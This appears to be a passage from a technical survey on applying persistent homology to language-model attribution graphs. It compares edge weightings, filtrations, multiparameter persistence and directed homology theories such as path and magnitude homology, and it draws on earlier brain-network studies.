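Every edge of a connected graph either belongs to the tree or closes a loop. The barcode is therefore a list of the edge weights in two groups, with V − 1 tree weights in H0 and the remaining E − V + 1 in H1. Songdechakraiwut and Chung (2020), in *Topological Learning for Brain Networks*, state this as a theorem. (They remove edges from weakest to strongest, so the H0 deaths here are births in their account, and the H1 births are deaths.)

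The grouping does carry information. Suppose we swap the weights of two edges in the example, so that Dallas – Austin has 0.5 and "say a capital" – Austin has 0.3. The six weights are the same, but the edge at 0.5 now closes a loop, and the capital piece stays separate until 0.3. The H0 deaths become 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the loops appear at 0.5 and 0.2. The new barcode correctly shows that the graph holds together less firmly.

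But very different graphs can have the same barcode. Suppose "Austin" has direct edges to Dallas (0.9), capital (0.8), Texas (0.6) and "say a capital" (0.5), and two weaker edges connect Dallas to Texas (0.3) and Texas to "say a capital" (0.2). The four strongest edges again form a tree, so every bar is the same as in the original example. An analyst would still describe the two graphs differently, because in the original the strongest route from Dallas to the answer passes through Texas, while here each node contributes mainly by itself.

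The barcode does distinguish the two earlier graphs, which both have edge scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The graph with two independent routes has no loop, and the graph with a single source has a loop that appears at 0.4. However, counting nodes would also distinguish them, because the first graph has five nodes and the second has four.

The effect of size is stronger in larger graphs. In a pruned attribution graph with a realistic size of 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, 299 edge weights would appear in H0 and 19,701 (98.5%) would appear as H1 births. A plot of the H1 births would therefore look almost the same as a histogram of all the weights.

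The number of loops also rises quickly with the number of nodes if the graph stays dense. A complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, has (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 independent loops, where p is the number of nodes (Dakurah, 2025, *Topologically Invariant Permutation Test*). That is 1,176 loops for 50 nodes and 4,851 for 100.

H0 also depends on size, though less obviously. A complete graph whose weights are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has no structure to find. For such a graph with n nodes, a classical result on random graphs, which Skraba and colleagues extend, implies that the last two pieces join at a threshold of around 1 − (ln n)/n, or about 0.95 for 100 nodes and 0.993 for 1,000. The larger graph seems more tightly connected only because each node has more chances of a strong edge.

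The total length of the H0 bars, by contrast, approaches a constant, ζ(3) ≈ 1.202, as the number of nodes in the same random graphs grows. (The total of 1.2 in the five-node example is close to this by coincidence.) A different distribution of weights would give a different limit. The review *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026) describes a method that calculates the expected births and deaths directly from the distribution of the edge weights.

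Two attribution graphs could therefore have different barcodes because one comes from a longer prompt or has more evenly spread influence. An analyst has to rule out both explanations before attributing the difference to how the graphs' parts connect.

### Origins in brain-network research

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with thresholds years before attribution graphs existed. In a functional brain network, the nodes are brain regions and the edge weights are usually correlations between their activity. Almost every pair of regions has some correlation, so researchers kept only the pairs whose correlation was above a cut-off.

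In 2011, Lee, Chung and colleagues showed in *Discriminative Persistent Homology of Brain Networks* that the same data could give a network that looked random, a small-world network (one with tight clusters but short paths between them), or a set of separate clusters, depending on the threshold. They called the existing ways of choosing a threshold "fairly ad-hoc" and proposed following the components across all thresholds instead. They described this as the first use of persistent homology on brain networks.

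They used PET scans of glucose use from 24 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 26 with autism and 11 controls. They built one network of 97 regions for each group and compared the H0 deaths. All three pairs of groups differed, with p-values between 0.030 and 0.037. Components merged sooner in the control network than in the other two. The method could not show which regions were responsible for these differences, because a barcode has no node labels.

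*Persistent Brain Network Homology From the Perspective of Dendrogram* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2012) added node labels to the H0 barcode to produce a dendrogram, a tree diagram that shows which components merge at each threshold. The groups were the same size as before, but the networks had 103 regions. This time the ADHD network became fully connected first, ahead of the controls, so the order of the groups may depend on how researchers divide the brain into nodes.

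The 2012 paper also tested how well different summaries could sort networks into the three groups. Each group had only one network, so Lee and colleagues made more by leaving out one child at a time, which gave 61 in total. These are some of the results:

| Summary used to compare networks | Networks sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Dendrogram (components with node labels) | 100% |
| Average shortest path length | 96.7% |
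| Small-worldness | 93.4% |
| Modularity (how well the network divides into clusters) | 60.7% |
| H0 barcode | 44.3% |

The test was easy because networks from the same group shared nearly all their data. Even so, the barcode did barely better than putting every network in the largest group, which would score 42.6%. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues used a distance that depends only on the largest difference between two barcodes. Their own explanation is that the barcode does not record which node is which.

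Later work extended the approach from components to loops. Chung and colleagues developed a statistical test for the number of loops and applied it to brain scans of twins to find out whether that number is heritable. They call the filtration a "threshold-free framework". *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, a review of topological methods for neural data, explains why a filtration is better than testing a few thresholds separately, which still discards most of the information in the weights.

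Comparing dendrograms, the remedy that worked best in the 2012 test, is harder with attribution graphs. Every brain network in that study had the same 103 regions, so Lee and colleagues could check when each pair of regions became connected. Two prompts usually activate different features, so their graphs may have few nodes in common. Comparing their dendrograms would first require deciding which features correspond, whereas barcodes can be compared without that step.

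## Choosing the edge weights and the order of entry

A barcode covers every threshold, but the analyst still chooses the numbers that the thresholds apply to. In *Motif-based filtrations for persistent homology*, Vila-Miñana, Jankowski and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of assigning these numbers to the same graphs. Weighting nodes by their number of edges could not distinguish between graphs in which every node has three edges, unless the method also filled in triangles. Weighting edges by the density of short cycles around them worked much better. An attribution graph already has weights, so the analyst has less to choose, but must still decide how to scale the weights, how to treat their signs, which nodes to include and when each node enters.

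### Raw weight, share of input, edge score or rank

Suppose the edges of the five-node example are directed, and their numbers are the sizes of direct contributions. "Austin" is the only logit and has weight 1. The table gives three possible values for each edge: the raw weight |A|, the share of the target's input, and the edge score from the standard pruning algorithm. The edge score is the share multiplied by the target's influence, which is 0.50 for Texas and 0.36 for "say a capital".

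| Edge | Raw weight | Share of target's input | Edge score | Running total of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Texas → Austin | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 50% |
| "say a capital" → Austin | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 69% |
| capital → "say a capital" | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Dallas → Austin | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 96% |
| Texas → "say a capital" | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 100% |

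In this example, raw weights and shares give the same order. The token "capital" joins "say a capital" at the second edge, and two pieces grow separately until the fourth edge connects them. With edge scores, "capital" joins last, and a single piece grows one node at a time. The spanning tree is the same in all three cases, but only the order from raw weights and shares suggests that the model works on the state and on naming a capital separately.

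Raw weights are the simplest choice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them for pruning, dropping every edge with |A| below a small cut-off, and earlier work on smaller networks also multiplied activations by weights. But raw weights depend on an arbitrary scale. If we halve the encoder weights and activation threshold of "say a capital" and double its decoder weights, the transcoder computes exactly the same function, but the two edges into the feature fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, and "capital" now joins last. Training may not fix the scale either, because the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends only on the product of a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vector, which this rescaling leaves unchanged.

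This rescaling does not change the shares. But an edge that supplies all of a feature's input gets the value 1 even if the feature has no effect on the answer, so some irrelevant features enter first.

The edge score corrects this by including the target's influence. It also behaves like a flow from the sources to the logit. The scores of the edges into a feature add up to its influence, as do the scores of the edges out of it. For example, 0.50 flows into Texas from Dallas, and 0.43 + 0.07 flows out. The disadvantage is that edges enter late where the model spreads its work over many features, because each edge there carries little of the flow.

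The last option is to use only the order of the edges, as *Classification of weighted networks through mesoscale homological features* (2015) does. *Cliques and Cavities in the Human Connectome* (2016) records each birth as an edge density, the number of edges present divided by the number possible. Ranks make graphs with differently spread weights easier to compare, but they discard the gaps between weights, and the edges must still be ranked by one of the other values. In the example, components merge at densities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and loops appear at 0.5 and 0.6, whether the order comes from raw weights or edge scores. The rank barcode therefore doesn't show that the components merge in a different order in each case.

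### Positive and negative edges

All of these values ignore sign. Suppose the direct edge from Dallas to Austin has weight −0.3, which means it works against the answer. With raw weights, a loop still appears at 0.3, although one of its routes raises the logit and the other lowers it. Absolute values also exaggerate inputs that cancel. If a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, its net input is 1, but normalizing the absolute values assigns each edge about half of the feature's input.

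One alternative is to build separate filtrations from the positive and negative edges. *Signed Graph Pre-Training and Prompt Learning* (2026) uses the positive edges alone as a baseline. In the example, the positive filtration would keep one loop, connecting Texas, "say a capital" and Austin, and the negative filtration would have a single edge. Neither would contain the loop that combines support and suppression. Separate filtrations also obscure indirect support. A feature that inhibits an inhibitor of the answer helps the answer, but both edges on that route are negative. Anyone who splits the signs should normalise first, because otherwise the −0.3 edge will count as 100% of Austin's negative input.

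*Signed Graph Pre-Training and Prompt Learning* instead proposes a method that keeps all the edges. It gives each node two numbers, its total positive and total negative weight, and builds the filtration from the distances between these pairs. On an attribution graph, this would group features with a similar balance of excitation and inhibition, even if they didn't contribute to each other.

A better compromise is to order the edges by absolute value and store their signs, so that an analyst can check whether a loop mixes support with suppression. No treatment of signs can recover the inhibition of a feature that was completely suppressed, because by default an attribution graph shows only active features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that stay inactive because features for known entities suppress them.

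### Error nodes, outputs and duplicate features

Error nodes have no inputs but can feed many features. If one contributed 0.7 to both Texas and "say a capital", the two pieces of the raw-weight filtration would join at 0.7 instead of 0.5, through an uninterpreted node. Deleting error nodes before normalisation would make Dallas appear to supply all of Texas's input, when it supplied only 0.9/1.6, or 56%. It is safer to include error nodes when computing shares and influence, then leave them out of the filtration. The remaining graph may still describe little of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes.

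The standard graph also has several logit nodes, and a feature that affects two competing answers can join pieces that are otherwise separate. Using one logit avoids this. Alternatively, the library that Hanna and colleagues built can trace the difference between two logits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences, with a different attribution method, to study why models prefer a wrong token to a correct one.

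Subtracting one logit from the other removes whatever supports both equally. This suits the question of why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but it could also remove "say a capital" and everything that feeds it, which the model may need for either answer. A suitable rival token isn't always available. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the rival put the model back on a correct path, and found clean pairs for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

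Keeping a separate node for each token position where a feature is active records where the model did each step, but it makes the graphs for longer prompts larger. The increase may be modest for factual prompts. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to edit facts in language models. About half of the nodes it kept were at the last token, and over 75% were either there or at the last token of the subject.

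Near-duplicate features are a more serious problem. Suppose the transcoder splits the Texas feature into three identical ones, each with an influence of 0.17 instead of 0.50. With edge scores, Dallas now first connects to Austin through the direct edge at 0.21 instead of through Texas at 0.43. The complete graph has 12 edges and 7 nodes, so the number of loops rises from 2 to 12 − 7 + 1 = 6, although the model is doing the same computation.

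Ameisen and colleagues often find several features with similar roles and group them by hand into "supernodes". They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Grouping features this way before building the filtration would remove many of the extra loops but make the barcode depend on human judgement.

### When nodes enter

So far, all nodes have been present from the start, as in *Persistence Homology of Networks* (2019) and *Topological Classification in a Wasserstein Distance Based Vector Space* (2022). This is simple, but every node adds an H0 bar. In an unpruned attribution graph, most of these bars would belong to unimportant features that are isolated until their first edge enters.

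Those bars disappear if each node enters with its first edge. *Forman-Ricci curvature and Persistent homology of unweighted complex networks* (2019) does this by deriving each node's value from the values of its edges. In the five-node example, raw weights then leave only the capital piece's finite bar. Edge scores leave no finite bars, because every merging edge after the first attaches a single new node.

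*Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* goes further and ignores nodes until they belong to a large enough cluster, which makes the barcode robust to outliers. But the minimum size is another number to choose, and with a minimum of three, the capital pair would never count as a cluster.

Attribution graphs allow another option, which is to let each node enter at its own influence. An edge's score is part of the flow through both of its ends, so it can't exceed the influence of either, and both nodes are always present when the edge arrives. In the example, Austin enters at 1 and Dallas at 0.71. Texas enters at 0.50 and joins Dallas immediately, and the pair joins Austin at 0.43. The only finite bar of nonzero length runs from 0.71 to 0.43, the range in which Dallas is already in the graph but its route to the answer is not. Unimportant nodes enter late and usually have short bars. (The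 choice of node entry also affects how stable the barcode is.)

### How the filtration relates to standard pruning

If the set of nodes is fixed, raising the standard edge threshold only adds edges, so the pruned graphs are nested and form a filtration. Lowering a threshold on the score gives the same sequence of graphs, labeled by score instead of by the standard threshold. The last column of the table above lists the standard threshold at which each edge enters. The fourth edge connects the graph at 85%, and the fifth closes a loop at 96%.

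When the node threshold changes, the recomputed scores can break this nesting, as with features A, B and C earlier. They can also change the loops. With an edge threshold of 82% and all five nodes, the standard algorithm keeps the first four edges in the table, which form a tree. If a stricter node threshold removes "say a capital", the less influential of the two features, Austin takes 0.67 of its remaining input from Texas and 0.33 from Dallas. The edges Dallas → Texas, Texas → Austin and Dallas → Austin then score 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. The first two make up only 80% of the total, so the algorithm also keeps the third, which closes a loop that was absent before the node was removed.

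When Parekh loosened both thresholds together across the three settings described earlier, the tightest graph was contained in the other two on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2 2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2 1B. Parekh then crossed the thresholds, for example pairing 0.6 for nodes with 0.99 for edges, and 0.9 with 0.95. With nine such settings, the edges common to all the graphs matched the edges of one graph on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the 20 Llama prompts.

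Crossed settings would often give this result even if the scores were not recomputed, because one graph has more nodes and the other has more of the weak edges. This is harmless, since neither setting is looser overall. But recomputing the scores is an obstacle to a filtration, because loosening a threshold can then remove an edge. Computing all the scores once, on the full graph, avoids this problem.

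### Two thresholds at once

Let G(a, t) contain every node with an influence of at least a, and every edge between those nodes with a score of at least t. If the scores are computed only once, lowering either threshold can only add nodes and edges to the graph. Botnan and Lesnick (2022), in *An Introduction to Multiparameter Persistence*, call a family of graphs nested in this way a bifiltration. They give a similar standard example in which one threshold selects data points by a value such as density, and the other connects points by distance.

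For one threshold, a bar is an interval. For two, the obvious equivalent is a region of the plane of settings. The number of regions containing two settings, one looser than the other, should equal the number of components or loops that survive from the tighter to the looser. Botnan and Lesnick prove that this is sometimes impossible. For loops, their example uses four settings, P, Q, R and S, where R and S are each looser than both P and Q:

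- P, Q and R have one loop each.
- The loop at P survives to both R and S.
- The loop at Q survives to R but not to S.

Since R has only one loop, a single region covers it, and that region must also contain P and Q. P has only one loop too, so the same region must contain S. But if the region contained both Q and S, the loop at Q would survive to S, and it doesn't.

This example requires loops that can be filled in, and a bare graph has nothing to fill them. Components are also complicated when there are two thresholds. With one threshold, every barcode is a combination of intervals. Brodzki, Burfitt and Pirashvili (2020) found in *On the complexity of zero-dimensional multiparameter persistence* that components still have infinitely many kinds of building block, even under restrictive assumptions. *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering*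 (2019) gives an infinite family that arises when one of the two thresholds has only three levels. So in general, no list of regions can serve as a complete barcode.

*Barcoding Invariants and Their Comparison* (2024) lists more than a dozen partial substitutes. The rank invariant, a basic one, counts the components or loops that survive between every pair of settings. The fibered barcode presents the same information more readably, as an ordinary barcode along each line on which neither threshold tightens. Letting nodes enter at their influence gives one of these lines, a = t. But a single line can miss a lot. Botnan and Lesnick describe a study of breast cancer images in which three two-threshold summaries predicted patient survival far better than summaries restricted to one diagonal line.

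As a practical alternative, Kerber and Russold (2024), in *Graphcode*, fix one threshold at several levels, compute an ordinary barcode at each, and connect the bars of neighbouring levels to show how components or loops at one level map into the next. For an attribution graph, each level could be a node threshold, and its barcode would cover all the edge thresholds. The worst-case running time grows with the cube of the graph's size, but it is closer to linear on realistic data.

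The connections in a graphcode depend on which loops the algorithm picks to represent the bars, so the same data can give different graphcodes. This matters less when a neural network learns from many examples, which is how Kerber and Russold use graphcodes. Their classifier was about as accurate as other two-threshold methods on standard graph datasets, and more accurate on artificial point clouds made of discs and rings. *Representing two-parameter persistence modules via graphcodes* (2025) develops the algebra further. Ordinary barcodes at three or four node levels are probably easier to use for comparing a few attribution graphs by eye.

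### Global and local cut-offs

The standard algorithm ranks all edges on one scale, which disadvantages layers that spread their computation over many features. A per-layer cut-off would rank each edge only against edges with targets in the same layer, so every layer would appear at every level. Liu and colleagues use an even more local rule. For each target, they rank the nodes that contribute to it, directly or indirectly, and keep the top ones until their combined share reaches a limit.

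In the five-node example, every target is in a different layer, so ranking direct edges within each layer or within each target gives the same result. Each target's strongest input enters first, so Dallas → Texas, Texas → Austin and capital → "say a capital" enter together, and the two separate pieces from the raw-weight filtration reappear.

Local cut-offs guarantee that every feature in the graph has an input, but they treat a feature that barely affects the answer like one that determines it. A global cut-off is therefore the better default for summarising how the model reached its answer. A local cut-off is useful for checking whether a layer enters late only because its effect is spread over many features.

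### A reasonable default

The choices below give an ordinary barcode, keep the graphs nested and stay close to standard pruning. The alternatives take little extra compute because they mostly reuse the same attribution graph. Hanna and Ameisen report that even computing a new graph takes between a few seconds and a minute or two for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. If a difference between two prompts disappears under one of the alternatives, it may come from the construction rather than the model.

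| Choice | Default | Reason | Alternative to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge value | Share of target's input × target's influence | Ignores arbitrary feature scales and reflects the effect on the answer | Rank of the same score |
| Timing of scores | Once, on the full graph | Keeps the graphs nested | Standard pruning at a few levels |
| Sign | Absolute value, with the sign stored | Keeps loops that mix support and suppression | Positive edges only |
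| Error nodes | In the normalisation, outside the filtration | Does not overstate how much the features explain | Error nodes included |
| Output | One logit with weight 1 | Avoids connections through competing answers | Difference between two logits |
| Repeated features | One node per feature and position | Requires no manual grouping | Near-duplicates grouped |
| Node entry | At the node's influence | Keeps unimportant nodes from dominating H0 | All nodes at the start |
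| Cut-off | Global | Favours what matters for the answer | Per layer or per target |
| Number of thresholds | One | Gives a complete barcode | Barcodes at several node levels |

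## Keeping the direction of the edges

The barcodes so far ignore the direction of edges, although attribution graphs are directed and no path returns to its starting node. Two different circuits can therefore look the same. In one, a token feeds two features that both feed the answer, and in the other, two tokens each feed the same two features. Without edge directions, both graphs are squares. Several kinds of homology for directed graphs exist, but they differ in which loops count as holes.

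### The directed flag complex

A clique is a group of nodes in which every pair has an edge. The flag complex fills in every clique, so a clique of three nodes becomes a solid triangle, a clique of four becomes a solid tetrahedron, and so on. The directed flag complex fills in only directed cliques. *Computing Persistent Homology of Directed Flag Complexes* (Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues, 2019) defines these as ordered lists of nodes in which each node has an edge to every later one. A clique enters the filtration when its last edge does, so loops can now die as well as appear.

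In the five-node example, Dallas → Texas, Texas → Austin and Dallas → Austin form a directed clique. The edge Dallas → Austin closes the loop and completes the triangle at the same threshold, so the loop's bar has length zero. The same happens when Texas → "say a capital" enters. The bare graph ends with two loops, while the directed flag complex has none at any threshold.

The directed flag complex of an acyclic graph is the same as the flag complex of that graph with the edge directions removed. If we list the nodes of any clique in the order in which the model computes them, every edge points forward, so every clique is a directed clique. Burfitt, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Computing singular simplicial homologies of digraphs and quivers*, study three related theories, one of which matches the directed flag complex. All three are the same when no pair of nodes has edges in both directions,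 as in attribution graphs, so switching between them would not help.

### Path homology

Path homology fills loops using directed paths instead of cliques. Grigor'yan, Lin, Muranov and Yau introduced it in 2012. Chowdhury and Mémoli extended it to filtrations in *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (2017) and proved that the resulting barcodes are stable.

An allowed p-path is a sequence of p + 1 nodes in which each node has an edge to the next. The boundary of a path, written ∂, is the sum of the shorter paths left after deleting one node at a time, with alternating signs:

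∂(ABC) = BC − AC + AB.

The space Ω_p contains the combinations of allowed p-paths whose boundaries also contain only allowed paths. A p-dimensional hole is a combination in Ω_p that has no boundary and is not the boundary of anything in Ω_(p+1). The homology group H_p = ker ∂_p / im ∂_(p+1) describes these holes.

The path ABC therefore belongs to Ω₂ only if the graph has the shortcut A → C. In a diamond with the routes A → B → D and A → C → D but no edge from A to D, neither ABD nor ACD qualifies. Their difference does, because the missing edge cancels:

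∂(ABD − ACD) = AB + BD − AC − CD.

The right-hand side is the loop around the diamond, so path homology fills it. If A and B each feed both C and D instead, the graph has no two-step path, so nothing can fill the loop.

Path homology still does not capture one aspect of direction, because reversing every edge in a network leaves its barcode unchanged. Chowdhury and Mémoli proved this after comparing 16,000 random networks with their reversals.

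### Magnitude and reachability homology

Magnitude homology records the lengths of routes. *Magnitude homology and Euler characteristics of directed acyclic graphs* (Huntsman, 2026) starts from d(u, v), the number of edges on the shortest directed route from u to v. The basic objects are lists of nodes (x₀, …, x_k) in which each node can reach the next. The length L of a list is the sum of the distances between neighbouring entries. The boundary map deletes each intermediate node in turn and adds the resulting lists with alternating signs, keeping only those that still have length L. The homology MH_(k,L) therefore has two indices, the number of steps k and the length L.

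In the chain A → B → C, the list (A, B, C) has length 2, and deleting B leaves (A, C), which also has length 2. The two lists cancel, so the chain has no class beyond its nodes and edges. (A class is an independent element of the homology, such as a hole.) In the diamond, deleting the middle node from either (A, B, D) or (A, C, D) leaves (A, D). The difference of the two lists therefore has no boundary, which gives one class with k = 2 and L = 2.

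Reachability homology adds an edge from u to v whenever a directed route of any length leads from u to v, then takes the flag complex. In the diamond, this adds A → D, which creates two triangles that fill the loop.

*The reachability homology of a directed graph* (2023) places the three theories in one spectral sequence, a calculation that proceeds through successive stages called pages. It studies reachability homology as the target of this sequence. *Bigraded path homology and the magnitude-path spectral sequence* (2024) locates magnitude homology on the first page and path homology along one axis of the second.

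In *Persistent reachability homology in machine learning applications*, Caputi, Meadows and Riihimäki (2025) tested reachability homology for detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings. It was more accurate than the directed flag complex in seven of eight comparisons, and its best accuracy was 82%. They think its main advantage is that it makes graphs smaller by merging nodes that can reach each other. An attribution graph has no such nodes, so reachability homology can only add edges to it.

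### Three patterns compared

The table shows four of these constructions applied to three small patterns. For the first three constructions, it gives the number of one-dimensional holes. For magnitude homology, it gives only the classes with at least one intermediate node, since every node and edge also produces a class.

| Pattern | Bare graph | Directed flag complex | Path homology | Magnitude homology |
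|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut triangle: A → B → C and A → C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, at length 2 |
| Diamond: A → B → D and A → C → D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, at length 2 |
| Two sources, two targets: A and B each feed C and D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three patterns is connected and has as many edges as nodes, so its bare graph has a hole. The triangle's magnitude class comes from the list (A, B, C), which has length 2 although C is one step from A. Deleting B would reduce that length, so the list's boundary is zero. The third pattern has no such class because none of its routes has an intermediate node. Reachability homology gives the same results as path homology here.

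Path homology and reachability homology can differ when a graph has longer routes. Suppose A reaches E by A → B → E and by A → C → D → E. These routes form a hole in path homology, where only shortcut triangles and diamonds can fill loops in an acyclic graph. Reachability homology has no hole, because A can reach every other node. Magnitude homology has a class at length 3, the length of the longer route.

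No single convention suits every question. In the triangle, the flag complex treats a direct effect and an indirect one as a single route, though an analyst may want to separate them. Path homology also does not distinguish the two small graphs used earlier to show what faithfulness curves miss. One had two independent routes to the output, and the other had a single source whose two routes rejoined. The second graph is a diamond, so neither graph has a hole under path homology. The bare graph and magnitude homology both distinguish them.

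### When every node feeds the logit

Attribution graphs pose a further problem for the flag complex because their edges can skip layers, so a feature can contribute directly to a logit many layers later. In an unpruned graph, most features that influence the answer probably have a direct edge to a logit, however weak.

Suppose that at some threshold every node except the logit has a direct edge to the logit. Adding the logit to the end of any directed clique that doesn't already contain it then gives another directed clique. So the flag complex is a cone with the logit at its tip, and a cone has no holes of any dimension because it can shrink to the tip. In a loop of features, for example, each edge forms a solid triangle with the logit, and together the triangles fill the loop.

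The same reasoning applies to any single loop whose nodes all have direct edges to the logit. In a diamond from a token to the logit, for example, all four edges might be present at 0.4, while the direct edge from the token to the logit enters at 0.02. The loop's bar would then run from 0.4 to 0.02, so its length would depend partly on the strength of an edge that most analysts would prune.

Path homology has the same problem. Let c be a combination of feature paths whose boundary is zero, and let cℓ be the same combination with each path extended to the logit ℓ. The boundary of cℓ is c, up to sign, so c is not a hole. A similar calculation covers combinations that already include the logit.

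Reachability homology requires even less, because indirect routes to the logit are enough. Once every node can reach the logit, all the holes disappear.

Magnitude homology is still informative, but less so about the logit. If every node is one step from the logit, deleting the last intermediate node from a list always reduces the list's total length. The classes from a source to the logit with at least one intermediate node are therefore the classes from that source to each feature, extended by one step.

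There are several possible remedies:

- **Remove the logit before building the complex.** Token nodes may have to go too, because the first token can feed features at every position and act as the tip of another cone. This leaves only loops among features. In the five-node example, both loops pass through "Austin", so none would remain.
- **Stop the filtration before the weak direct edges enter.** This keeps the logit but brings back an arbitrary threshold.
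- **Keep only edges between neighbouring layers.** This prevents shortcut triangles, but it discards real contributions.
- **Use the bare graph.** Nothing fills its loops, though their number mostly reflects how many edges the graph has.

The bare graph is the safest choice for a first analysis because its loops have a simple meaning. A flag complex without the logit and token nodes is a reasonable second check on how the features connect to one another.

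### Exact results for fully connected networks

For ordinary feedforward networks, the homology of the wiring is known exactly. Chowdhury, Gebhart and colleagues (2019), in *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks*, considered networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer and no other. Let the L layers have widths n₁, …, n_L, with V neurons and E edges in total. They proved two results:

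- The directed flag complex has one component, 1 − V + E loops and no higher holes.
- Path homology has (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)…(n_L − 1) holes of dimension L − 1 and no others. (This is the reduced version, which does not count the single component.)

A network with layers of 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons has 14 neurons and 38 edges. Its flag complex therefore has 25 loops, while its path homology has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 holes of dimension 3. These numbers depend only on the architecture, so they are a baseline for what appears when a filtration removes weak edges.

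Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on small networks trained to classify irises, with layers of 4, 10 and 3 neurons. The full network has 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 two-dimensional holes. As they removed edges, starting with the weakest, this number fell gradually, while the number of one-dimensional holes rose and then fell. The pattern was similar across ten random initializations. They report no comparison with untrained networks, so the curves may reflect the architecture and the spread of the weights as much as anything the networks learned.

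The theorems do not apply to attribution graphs because the proofs assume that no edge skips a layer. Without edges that skip layers, three neurons cannot form a triangle, so the flag complex fills no loops. For example, three fully connected layers of two neurons each have 8 edges and 3 loops in total. Adding the four edges from the first layer to the third fills every loop and leaves a hollow octahedron, which has one two-dimensional hole.

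A single edge that skips layers can also change path homology. A chain of four neurons, one per layer, has no holes. Adding an edge from the first neuron to the last creates a one-dimensional hole, because the resulting loop consists of a three-step route and a one-step route and contains no triangle or diamond.

### One source and one target

Magnitude homology splits into separate parts for each pair of start and end nodes. An analyst can therefore ask about the routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without including the rest of the graph. Huntsman reduces each part to a short list of whole numbers, the Euler characteristics

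χ_L = Σ_k (−1)^k β_(k,L),

where β_(k,L) is the number of independent classes in MH_(k,L) from the source s to the target t.

These numbers do not require computing the homology. Let Z be the matrix with entry q^d(u,v) in row u and column v, or 0 if u cannot reach v. Then

(Z⁻¹)_st = Σ_L χ_L q^L.

The calculation works backwards from the target. Set f(t) = 1, and for every other node v let f(v) be minus the sum of q^d(v,w) f(w) over all the other nodes w that v can reach. For the diamond, f(D) = 1 and f(B) = f(C) = −q, so

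f(A) = −(−q² − q² + q²) = q².

The only nonzero Euler characteristic is χ₂ = 1, which matches the class in the table. If there were n parallel two-step routes instead of two, the answer would be (n − 1)q².

In the complete five-node graph, the result from Dallas to Austin is q² − q. The direct edge contributes −q, and the route through Texas contributes q². The longer route through Texas and "say a capital" adds nothing, because Dallas can reach "say a capital" only through Texas.

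Huntsman's bottleneck theorem generalizes this effect. If two graphs meet at a single node and every route from source to target passes through it, all the magnitude homology from source to target is zero. The proof pairs each list of nodes that skips the bottleneck with the same list with the bottleneck inserted, so every class cancels.

Two diamonds in series therefore score 0, however clearly each one splits and rejoins. If we replace the node between them with two nodes that each keep all of the original's connections, the score is 1. The Euler characteristic measures parallel structure that extends all the way from source to target. For a graph with several internal bottlenecks, computing it separately for each part makes more sense.

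Near-duplicate features distort this measure too. A chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a value of 0, but splitting Texas into three near-duplicates, as in the earlier example, raises it to 2. In a fully connected layered graph, the layers' contributions multiply, so duplicates in several layers can have a very large effect. Weak direct edges also matter, because they bypass bottlenecks and distance here is the number of edges, regardless of their weight.

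Huntsman tested the method on two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with three hidden layers and one with five, each layer having 128 neurons. For each input pixel, output digit and true class, the method kept 64 neurons per hidden layer and 128 edges between neighbouring hidden layers, so every graph for a given network had the same size. Plotting the Euler characteristic for each pixel produced images in which the digits were recognisable.

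This fixed size matters because an earlier version had given a misleading result. Huntsman had found a very strong correlation between the logarithm of the average Euler characteristic and the entries of the confusion matrix, which counts how often a network assigns each class to each digit. The correlation came from the size of the graphs, which combined data from many inputs and grew with the number of inputs.

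The controlled result is more convincing, but it is still only visual. The scores that select neurons and edges also weight each image by the brightness of the chosen pixel, so some of the outline could reflect where the ink lies instead of how the network processes it. Running the same steps on an untrained network would help separate the two.

### Testing groups of neurons directly

In a flag complex, three nodes that are all linked in pairs automatically form a three-way relation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, instead tests directly whether larger groups are related. For a set of inputs, the method suppresses one or more neurons together and checks whether a target neuron's activation changes by more than a fixed margin. It suppresses the neurons by gradually changing the input, so that the network stays in a state it can reach.

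If the change is statistically significant, the suppressed neurons followed by the target form a directed simplex, such as an edge or a solid triangle. All of its faces must already be present. The simplex's filtration value depends on how much suppression is needed before the effect appears and persists.

Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, these edges can point backwards, because suppressing a neuron in a late layer changes the input, which can change an earlier neuron. In the hand-built networks that Bleher studied, at most half of the edges ran from a neuron to one that it feeds directly. Established circuit-finding methods largely agreed with the method on those edges, keeping all of them in 26 of 32 comparisons.

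The networks had only seven or eight hidden neurons and sorted points in a plane by quadrant. In the hand-built network with one simple feature per first-layer neuron, the edges that entered first matched the intended computation. Trained networks gave much larger complexes, some of dimension four, with up to 365 simplices compared with at most 23 for the hand-built networks.

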